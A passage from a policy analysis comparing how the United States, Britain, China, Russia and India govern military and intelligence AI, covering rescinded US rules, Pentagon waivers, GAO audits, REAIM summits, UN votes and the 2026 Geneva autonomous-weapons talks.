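Military and intelligence AI outside weapons had principles for four years but few detailed rules. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, later known as NSM-25, changed this in October 2024. As Cheverton observed, most of its restrictions were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). This barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

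- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
- infer someone's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
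- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge;
- make the final decision on a person's asylum claim or immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The list was less strict than it looks. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and the ban on casualty estimates was in effect a testing requirement. Nothing in the list banned mass surveillance as such. The ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights would not have applied to an agency that used AI to watch everybody.

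The rules for "high-impact" uses probably mattered more. A use was high-impact if an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger safety, privacy or human rights, among other things. The framework presumed that certain uses were high-impact, including identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where this could affect their liberty.

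An intelligence agency that wanted software to flag possible terrorists among visa applicants first had to write down what the software was for, how it might fail, and why it was better than other ways of doing the job. The agency was not supposed to use the software unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It also had to test the software in realistic conditions, check the quality of its data, look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and train staff not to trust it too readily. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped to develop the software had to evaluate it. The agency then had to monitor the software regularly. None of the voluntary texts sets out pre-use checks in comparable detail.

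An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if complying would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or increase certain risks. The officer couldn't delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days.

The framework required departments to publish the number of waivers every year, along with any categories they added to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. But the inventory of high-impact systems went to the national security adviser, not to the public, and the framework gave nobody a right to sue.

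Agencies had 180 days to adopt the practices. The deadline was 22 April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office.

### What changed in 2026

Cheverton thought in 2025 that NSM-25 seemed to fit Trump's outlook, since its main aim was to keep America ahead. It survived his first year, but in June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, because Biden's officials wrote it to carry out a section of NSM-25. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the forces dependent on single vendors.

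The new memorandum requires national security agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, to test it, and to be able to monitor and correct it. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable. These requirements cover much of what the Pentagon meant in 2020 by "reliable" and "governable". Nothing in the memorandum corresponds to "equitable", unless one counts its ban on embedding ideological bias.

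The larger change is in what limits an agency's use of AI. The framework ruled out a few uses, such as guessing someone's religion from their face, even if government lawyers thought them legal. The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so they may use it for any surveillance that is authorised and lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* asks whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what is lawful. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to protect rights in practice.

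The public part of presidential guidance on AI also no longer bans taking humans out of nuclear decisions. This change matters less because Congress had already endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in a statement of policy in the defence act for 2025.

It is unclear what rules now apply to AI in national security systems. Biden's officials had specified that all AI in federal agencies would fall under either the civilian rules or the framework. After Trump removed the framework, national security systems were covered by neither. He ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, by September 2026, and told officials to keep it as consistent with the civilian rules as was appropriate. Depending on how they read "appropriate", the new policy could restore much of what he had removed. He also ordered a classified annex.

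Directive 3000.09 was due for an update by the same deadline. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for revising the directive's definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. No new version seems to be public yet. If the 2023 text is still in force, the directive is the most durable of the American rules, having survived three changes of president.

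### Speed and the power to waive rules

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had changed its priorities five months before the memorandum. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary told the forces that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*). He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves very little time to test a model for a new military purpose.

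He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. Neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09 is in a statute, and the strategy doesn't mention either of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board could waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, but nothing in the strategy's wording prevents it.

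The strategy keeps the term "responsible AI", which Defense One (2026) reported was among the blockers, but gives it a new meaning under a heading that contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Under the strategy, models should be free of ideological "tuning" and of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", a demand that has led to disputes with AI companies. Officials must also bring existing AI guidance into line with these requirements. The 2020 principles have not been explicitly repealed, and GAO still described them in October 2026 as the basis of responsible AI.

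Few specific rules now cover software that studies drone footage and recommends targets to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. The software does not attack anything by itself, so on most readings it isn't an autonomous weapon and doesn't need the directive's senior review. The framework would probably have covered it, either as a high-impact use or, if it estimated casualties, through the ban on untested estimates. Since June 2026, only the law of war, the 2020 principles and the memorandum's general requirement for testing have applied to it.

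The worry about speed is also most acute here. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026).

Members of Congress have proposed ways to address the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan to require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for 2027 would put the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment into law. A board that can waive only non-statutory rules could not waive a legal duty, even if the phrase stayed as vague as it is now.

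The act for 2026 already imposes some duties of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out that the act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and to create a steering committee on advanced AI made up of senior officials.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own rules

The United States is unusual in that outsiders can measure some of the gap between its published rules and its practice.

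GAO's October 2026 audit is the best evidence. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 responsible AI tasks it set itself four years earlier. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council, where the services are supposed to sort out problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. That may be true, and some of that work was presumably useful, but three people can't closely supervise the 378 uses of AI the department had counted by then.

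The office has also lost standing. Its chief used to report to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the department moved the office under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The undersecretary has since taken on setting up the Barrier Removal Board, and so oversees both the people who write guidance on responsible AI and the board that can waive it.

The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four answered that no requirement for their system matched the department's priorities for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The auditors selected only ten of 378 systems, so these proportions shouldn't be generalised to the rest. But the offices responsible for the systems gave the answers themselves, and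 they had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

Weapons testing has a similar problem. By law, the Pentagon has an independent office that judges whether new weapons work. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the department's fast routes for buying equipment. These programmes include weapons with and without AI, but the directive's requirement for realistic testing is weaker if the independent testers don't oversee a programme.

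The department finished 35 of the 64 tasks, so the principles had some effect on how it works. The findings don't show that a badly tested system has hurt anyone. GAO could publish all of them, which undermines the critics' claim that secrecy always stops outsiders from checking. But GAO can only recommend that the department fill the vacant posts and give the council a proper charter.

### Britain

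Britain's rules are less detailed than the 2024 American framework but have lasted better. Conservative ministers published the main policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. Its principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A strategy published alongside it commits Britain to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever role AI plays in the surrounding systems.

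Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the policy. That November the defence ministry turned it into an internal order, Joint Service Publication 936. Its first part is public and mandatory for those who work in defence. Senior officers across the ministry are personally accountable for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and test systems throughout their life cycles, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The order's standard for human control is "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this with the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is about as open to interpretation.

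Under most of these arrangements, the ministry supervises itself. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems concluded that reality had not lived up to the aspiration in the policy's title, and asked for more openness about the ministry's ethics advisers. The order came out a year later and may have improved matters, but this is difficult to judge because there seems to be no public audit comparable to GAO's.

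British civil law allows exemptions for security under tighter controls than the voluntary principles do. The Data Protection Act 2018 lifts many of its duties where national security or defence requires it, and has a separate part for the intelligence services. A minister can certify that an exemption is required, but a person directly affected can challenge the certificate before a tribunal. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judge must approve most warrants agencies use to collect communications, and a commissioner with access to secret files inspects the agencies' work afterwards.

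Neither law was written for AI, but both cover the data that an agency feeds into a model. Among the five countries, they come closest to providing the security-cleared, independent inspectors Ní Aoláin wanted. The division-of-labour argument is therefore fairly strong for Britain's intelligence agencies. It is weaker for the armed forces, where no equivalent commissioner reviews targeting software.

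### China

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN arms conference. It asked states, especially major powers, to be prudent and not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. It also said that weapons should remain under human control, that people should bear ultimate responsibility, and that operators should have the necessary training. Much of this is compatible with the British policy.

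China, by contrast, addressed the paper to all countries. It has not published a directive requiring the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to follow the same advice, or named anyone to check that it does. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which publishes few of its regulations. The commission may well have strict internal rules on AI, since commanders everywhere dislike weapons that behave unpredictably, but outsiders can't compare them with UNESCO's text. Because Xi has held the post since 2012, nobody can say whether any such rules would survive a change of leader.

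A 2022 Chinese paper suggests how narrow a ban Beijing might accept. It proposes prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and lists their characteristics, including that humans have no control over them at any stage, that nobody can stop them once launched, and that they learn and expand their own capabilities. If a weapon must have all of these characteristics to be unacceptable, an army could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, which it would probably want anyway.

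China's civil rules do not cover the military. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, which excludes models the PLA builds for its own use. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission. The Personal Information Protection Law does apply to state bodies, including the police, but they need not notify people when doing so would interfere with their duties. The law also allows cameras that identify people in public places if public security requires them. It therefore permits much more than UNESCO's statement that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, which China joined in adopting three weeks after the law took effect.

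Military-civil fusion, the policy of developing technology jointly for the economy and the armed forces, makes it harder to defend having separate rules for civilian and military AI. The State Council's 2017 national AI plan calls for ethical norms. It also calls for AI to move in both directions between civilian and military users, and to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. A laboratory may therefore develop a vision model under published civilian norms and pass it to an army whose norms are unknown.

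Commercial AI moves into the security services in much the same way in the United States, where Trump's memorandum directs agencies to adapt it and share it across those services. The main difference is how much the public knows about the rules the services follow, and that gap has narrowed since June 2026.

### Russia

Russia has one of the plainest exemptions. Its main domestic code, the voluntary AI Ethics Code that large Russian companies began signing in October 2021, applies only to systems used for civilian purposes. A month later, Russia and UNESCO's other members adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, which has no express military exemption. Russia's personal data law also excludes data classified as a state secret.

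In 2023, Russia gave the UN-backed expert group on autonomous weapons a paper on its armed forces' concept for developing and using weapons with AI. In the group's talks, Russia has accepted that humans should keep control but insisted that each state should choose the form of that control. It also holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. This position is a pure form of the division-of-labour argument. However, the paper was written for diplomats, and Russia does not appear to have published instructions to officers that put the concept into effect, a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, or a standard for testing them. Nor does it appear to have published equivalent rules for AI in its intelligence services.

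As parties to Additional Protocol I, Russia, China and Britain must also review new weapons, but none of them has to publish the results. It is unclear whether Russia's or China's approach would outlast its government.

### India

India is further along than Russia, though its public documents leave large gaps. In 2019 the defence ministry set up a Defence AI Council, chaired by the minister, and an agency to run AI projects. In October 2024 it launched the Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework for the armed forces, with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

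Those headings omit human control and accountability, which are central to the American and British lists, though the detailed guidance may cover both. It is unclear from the announcement whether the army, navy and air force must use the framework, or what happens to a system that performs badly. India has at least told its developers what to look for when they evaluate a system, which is roughly what UNESCO recommends.

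India's civil rules give the security services wide exemptions. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the government can exempt any state body it names from the Act on grounds such as national security or public order. The Right to Information Act of 2005 doesn't apply to listed intelligence and security organisations, including the military's main research agency, except for information about corruption or human rights violations. India has no parliamentary committee with legal powers to oversee its intelligence agencies, and it appears to have published no rules on how those agencies may use AI. Narendra Modi has governed since 2014, so none of the recent policies has been through a change of government.

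### The doctrines compared

The table compares published military and intelligence rules with the strictest voluntary text on each subject, whether or not the state endorsed that text. The ratings are based on the written rules and do not measure compliance. "Matched" means the doctrine is at least as strict as the voluntary text. "Weakened" means it is less strict, or that a government has stated the idea without publishing a rule that binds its own forces. "Absent" means the published rules do not cover the subject. "Unknown" means rules may exist but are not public.

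| | Human oversight | Transparency | Accountability | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2024 to June 2026 | Weakened: "appropriate" judgment over weapons | Weakened: waiver counts and some lists public, but no general duty to tell the people affected | Matched: named officials, reports of misuse, whistle-blower procedures, outside auditors | Matched: realistic tests before high-impact use |
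| United States since June 2026 | Weakened: the 2023 directive, pending its update | Unknown: no public reporting in the memorandum, and the replacement policy is unclear | Weakened: commanders answerable, but the framework's reporting duties are gone | Matched: testing required, though a board can waive non-statutory steps |
| Britain | Weakened: "context-appropriate" involvement | Weakened: policy public, individual systems mostly not | Weakened for the forces: responsible officers, little outside review | Matched: required throughout a system's life |
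| China | Weakened: urged on all states | Unknown | Weakened: urged on all states | Unknown |
| Russia | Weakened: each state chooses the form | Unknown | Weakened: left to existing law | Unknown |
| India | Absent from the announced principles | Weakened: a stated principle, with wide secrecy exemptions | Absent from the announced principles | Matched: evaluation guidance, perhaps not compulsory |

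Some of these ratings are debatable. A reader who measured each state only against texts it had endorsed would raise the United States to "matched" on human oversight. A reader who cared more about whether requirements are binding than about their content might lower India's rating on testing.

The doctrines cover testing best, and armed forces have an obvious motive for it because they suffer when their own equipment fails. No doctrine matches the voluntary texts on transparency. Secrecy explains only part of this, since Biden's officials found that they could at least promise to publish the number of waivers without revealing anything to an enemy. No published doctrine in the five countries repeats UNESCO's rejection of mass surveillance. Defenders of the exemption can fairly claim that Britain and the United States have put something in place of the principles for weapons. For surveillance,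 they have a reasonable case in Britain, where judges and a commissioner oversee it, but a weak one in China, Russia or India.

The American experience also suggests that substitutes last longer when they suit the agencies they govern. Directive 3000.09 has been in place for fourteen years, perhaps because it lets the Pentagon build what it wants and helps keep weapons from misfiring. The framework, which restricted what agencies could do to people, lasted twenty months. Both were executive documents that a new administration could rewrite on its own. Trump removed the framework with a one-sentence subsection, whereas repealing Britain's Investigatory Powers Act would take a vote in Parliament.

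## Whether states accept voluntary rules for military AI

Principles shared with other governments would be slightly harder to drop than a national defence doctrine, but states should be willing to accept them if the division-of-labour argument is right. A state that keeps its army out of UNESCO's text only because UNESCO is the wrong place to discuss armies should have little objection to similar principles in a forum designed for military AI.

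Several forums on voluntary rules for military AI have existed since 2023, and most states have supported something in at least one of them. But support for the most detailed voluntary text fell in 2026, and the United States, which led much of the early work, now opposes most of it.

### Washington's declaration of 2023

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain it paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration.

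It contains ten measures. States should have their armed forces adopt these principles, take steps to ensure that they use military AI lawfully, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence systems, and minimise unintended bias. They should give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use throughout its life, train its operators, and guard against failures, for example by being able to switch it off. Staff should take appropriate care, and defence personnel should be able to audit methods and data. The measures apply to weapons, intelligence analysis and payroll software.

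The declaration was more specific about testing and shutdown than the OECD's principles were in 2023, but it is much weaker on transparency. Steene and Jenks point out that the paragraph on audits doesn't require that anyone outside a state's own defence establishment be able to inspect a system. Endorsing governments promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and they decide what is appropriate.

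The declaration required little change from the United States. The paragraph on bias comes from the Pentagon's 2020 principles, and Directive 3000.09 already required senior reviews of most autonomous weapons. Washington was mostly inviting other states to adopt rules it had written for itself, though these could still change a good deal for an army that had none. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that clause was gone by November, when Washington announced the first endorsements.

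Thirty-two states had endorsed the US declaration on military AI by 1 November 2023, and the State Department counted 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). An early list in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* did not include China, Russia, Israel or Ukraine. DailyAI guessed that China and Russia may have objected more to who wrote the declaration than to its contents, and that Israel and Ukraine stayed out because they were using AI in their own wars.

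### Three summits

The Hague summit was the first in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Companies, academics and campaigners attend as well as governments. Each summit has produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Governments attending | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | No firm figure | Between 50 and just over 60, depending on the source | Endorsed | Endorsed |
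| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | Declined | Declined |

*US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, gives the number of signatories in 2023 as more than 60. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives it as more than 50. Both list China as a signatory, although China recommended at the time that governments work through the UN.

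*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters article in Dawn, reports that 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and Spain's Foreign Ministry lists 45 in *A Coruña Declaration*. The number of signatories has therefore fallen since Seoul, but by less than the first reports suggested.

Thirty-one of those 45 states are in Europe or on its edge. Only four are African and three Latin American. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list. Five EU members are missing, and four of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) border Russia. Fear of invasion does not always stop governments from signing, since Finland and Norway also border Russia and both signed. Ukraine signed too, in the middle of a war in which it relies heavily on drones.

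The text they endorsed, *Pathways to Action* by REAIM (2026), is more practical than the Pentagon's five principles. It invites states to review AI-enabled weapons for legality, keep audit trails, record incidents, and limit each system to uses for which it has passed tests. Software that advises commanders should support human judgement without replacing it. Other items are softer; for example, states need only "consider" risk assessments before deployment.

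The text also contains its own security exemptions. Governments should share information on their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and the same condition applies to visits to one another's facilities. The condition is reasonable for inspections of a secret laboratory, but it also covers general information about oversight, which Britain and the United States have published without obvious harm. Moving the subject to a military forum therefore doesn't settle who decides what security requires.

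RSIS notes that the text left out three recommendations from a commission set up by the Netherlands: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons use, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS blames the nuclear omission on nuclear-armed states, which don't want conditions on their arsenals. Pressure may also have come from governments opposed to nuclear weapons. Some Latin American governments had objected to the Seoul text because they thought mentioning nuclear weapons at all might legitimise them.

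### Why governments declined in A Coruña

Neither the United States nor China seems to have published a formal explanation for refusing to endorse *Pathways to Action*. Before the summit, Just Security predicted that the United States would not take an active part, citing the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and its "any lawful use" standard. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both countries also sent much smaller delegations than they had sent to Seoul.

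China's delegation supported much of the declaration's content. According to the foreign ministry's summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the delegation's leader called for human control of weapons, compliance with humanitarian law and a role for the UN. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state newspaper Beijing Daily, argued that China did not sign because "responsible use" was too vague, the text could entrench Western dominance, and China needed room to develop and deploy its own military AI. His reasons are plausible, but they are a journalist's account, and the ministry did not adopt them.

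Other governments had different worries. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries won't observe them. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the finding from environmental treaties that specific obligations reduce participation, although here states were only invited to adopt the policies.

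### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly limited its March 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI to non-military uses and took up military AI separately that December. According to Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I*, resolution 79/239 was the Assembly's first specifically on military AI, and covers intelligence, logistics and cyber operations as well as weapons. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views in a report, but up to that point, handling military and non-military AI separately was working as its defenders had promised.

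The United States voted for that text but, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, voted against its successor a year later. In their *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and over American soldiers. The resolution mainly arranged three days of informal talks and created no such regime. The diplomats also praised the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles as firsts, and welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN". Three months later, however, the United States did not endorse a text put forward outside the UN in A Coruña.

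India voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India (2025) explained that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, where it thinks only humanitarian law applies. India's position matters because defenders of the exemptions often say that both bodies of law cover what the principles leave out. *Pathways to Action* mentions human rights law too, which may be one reason India isn't on Spain's list.

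The votes recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* show that support drops as texts become more specific about the most dangerous weapons:

| Resolution, December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed it |
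| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same three opposed it, and China abstained |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain and France joined the opponents |

The nuclear resolution demanded human control over command and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Britain has already promised human political control of its own weapons, so it presumably objected to something else, perhaps the reference to elimination or the scope of the demand. But a state may accept a limit in its own policy and still refuse it when other governments write it.

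In 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. About as many supported the previous year's resolution. There appears to be no public record yet of a 2026 vote on military AI in general.

Russia has voted against nearly every UN text on military AI but has promoted one on civilian AI. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Russia had proposed the draft and that it excluded military uses.

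### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The treaty restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the treaty and decide what to do about autonomous weapons. According to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

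Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour of a binding instrument by the middle of the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year. The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says states agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

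The expert group now has a mandate to write an instrument, whereas before it worked only on elements that one might contain, so headlines calling this a collapse or a dead end were a bit harsh. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab News, gives 2028 as the deadline. But the parties left open whether the result will be a treaty or another voluntary text. They also kept the consensus rule, so a single government can block the final version.

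Reports differ on who was responsible for the weaker outcome. The Associated Press and the Guardian emphasised Russia's opposition, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. If so, it was willing to discuss a voluntary text in Geneva, but only on a slow timetable.

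### What states outside the great powers want

The best evidence on smaller states comes from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN body, which ran five regional consultations in 2025 to prepare for the A Coruña summit. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises what governments said, mostly without naming countries. Its author, Afina, attended all five consultations. South Korea and Spain, which hosted the last two summits, paid for the study, but it includes plenty of criticism of the summits.

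Many governments preferred to negotiate at the UN, where they know the rules and every state has a seat. Some saw REAIM as Western-led and worried about double standards. Small foreign ministries also can't afford to send experts to several overlapping sets of talks. RSIS doubts that the UN process drew support away from the summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. That shows the sponsors saw no conflict, but a ministry with one official for the whole subject may still have to choose which talks to attend.

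Some obstacles were practical. A few governments first saw the 2024 text at the summit itself, too late to get approval at home. Others had no national policy on military AI, or no ministry clearly in charge of it. Some delegates had trouble with visas or with documents in English. Afina concludes that failing to endorse a text did not necessarily mean a lack of political will, and many governments that rejected the Seoul text kept coming to the consultations.

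Governments also wanted different things from the texts. Those that expect to buy military AI from abroad asked for guidance on procurement, information about how suppliers train and test their systems, and rules on who pays when something goes wrong after a sale. Several wanted the texts to address armed groups and criminal gangs that get hold of AI. Others wanted a clearer account of human control, including whether pressing a button to approve a machine's choice should count, a question most of the official texts leave unanswered.

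Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean extended their consultation to policing, border security and organised crime, because their armed forces often do this work. Separate rules for civilian and military AI are based on the assumption that civilian life and security are separate. Where soldiers patrol cities, a text on "the military domain" could miss much of the army's use of AI, and so could a civilian text that excludes the army.

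### Forum, government or limits

Dislike of the forum, a change of government and unwillingness to accept limits all explain some of the refusals, but in different countries.

The choice of forum does not explain the US position well, because the United States asked for talks outside the UN and then declined the text that such talks produced. A change of government fits the timing almost perfectly. The Biden administration launched the 2023 declaration, endorsed the first two summit texts and voted for the 2024 resolutions, and the Trump administration has since declined or opposed their successors. But the change of government doesn't explain the motive, since the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles during Trump's first term. The most likely motive is that the current administration does not want limits beyond the law, or at least not ones that foreigners help to write, as it still cites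 the Pentagon's own rules with pride.

China's positions have varied under the same leader. Its preference for the UN explains why it declined to endorse the last two summit texts but did not oppose the General Assembly's general resolution on military AI. That preference doesn't explain why China endorsed the 2023 text, or why it abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN, the forum it says it prefers. China also seems somewhat reluctant to accept limits.

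Russia is the clearest example of an unwilling state. It has resisted new rules at the General Assembly and in Geneva, where the talks are explicitly about weapons and the consensus rule gives it a veto. Because it holds that existing humanitarian law is enough, it would not accept more rules in any forum.

The reasons most of the other states declined in A Coruña are less clear. Nearly all states voted for the UN's resolution on military AI and about half want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so a general dislike of limits can't fully explain their decision. However, many of them have little advanced military AI, so they give up little by supporting limits. Horowitz and Kahn add that governments unsure of their relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that it might oppose, so the American change of government may have led other states to decline too. The Netherlands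 and South Korea could test how much the forum mattered by putting the text of *Pathways to Action* to a vote at the General Assembly. If the 40 governments that attended without endorsing it voted in favour, the forum or the paperwork was probably the main obstacle.

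## Whether endorsing the principles changed what states did

A government can endorse principles without acting on them. The OECD, UNESCO and a team of university researchers who follow the G20 monitor how governments apply the civilian AI principles, but they mostly count policies and meetings and almost ignore armies, intelligence agencies and police. The evidence on surveillance is messier but more informative, and it gives little sign that UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance has changed what any government does.

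### The OECD's count of policies

In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD concluded that adherents were implementing its Recommendation. Most of the evidence came from a database of national AI policies, which by January 2024 contained 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The EU and the 46 governments that had adhered by then accounted for 850 of them. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017.

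The OECD invites a contact point in each jurisdiction to report policies twice a year, so governments decide what to report about themselves. Few delegates seem to have answered the whole OECD questionnaire. Seventeen respondents picked the main opportunities of generative AI and only seven picked the main risks, yet the OECD attributed the resulting list of risks to "most Adherents". The OECD reviewed its ten principles and found progress on each.

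The count is a poor measure of compliance because an initiative can be anything from a statute to a scholarship. The report includes Korean school textbooks on AI ethics along with the EU's AI Act. The principles also cannot have caused everything that the OECD lists under them, because some of its examples are older than the 2019 Recommendation, including a 2016 French law on the transparency of government algorithms and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

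In the database, endorsing one voluntary text can now count as progress in implementing another. One entry, the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), summarises a UNESCO document. Another, which a national contact point added in May 2026, is UNESCO's Recommendation itself.

The 2024 report has no section on defence, policing or intelligence. It mentions surveillance when describing the US State Department's advice to American companies that deal in surveillance products. It also cites a presidential memorandum on national security, but only as an example of better access to traceable federal data. Its figure for American research spending, a request for $1.8 billion in 2023, excludes defence.

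To measure compliance, the OECD would have to look at systems in use. It could ask, for instance, how many police forces with facial recognition can explain a match to the person they stopped. American auditors came much closer to this when they asked the Pentagon about ten of its AI systems, although the sample was small.

### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO relies only partly on governments' descriptions of themselves. Under its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), an independent consultant or research organisation assesses each country, with help from a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society. The questionnaire covers laws, society, research and education, the economy, and infrastructure. For most laws and policies, it covers whether they exist and, more usefully, whether anyone has assessed if they work.

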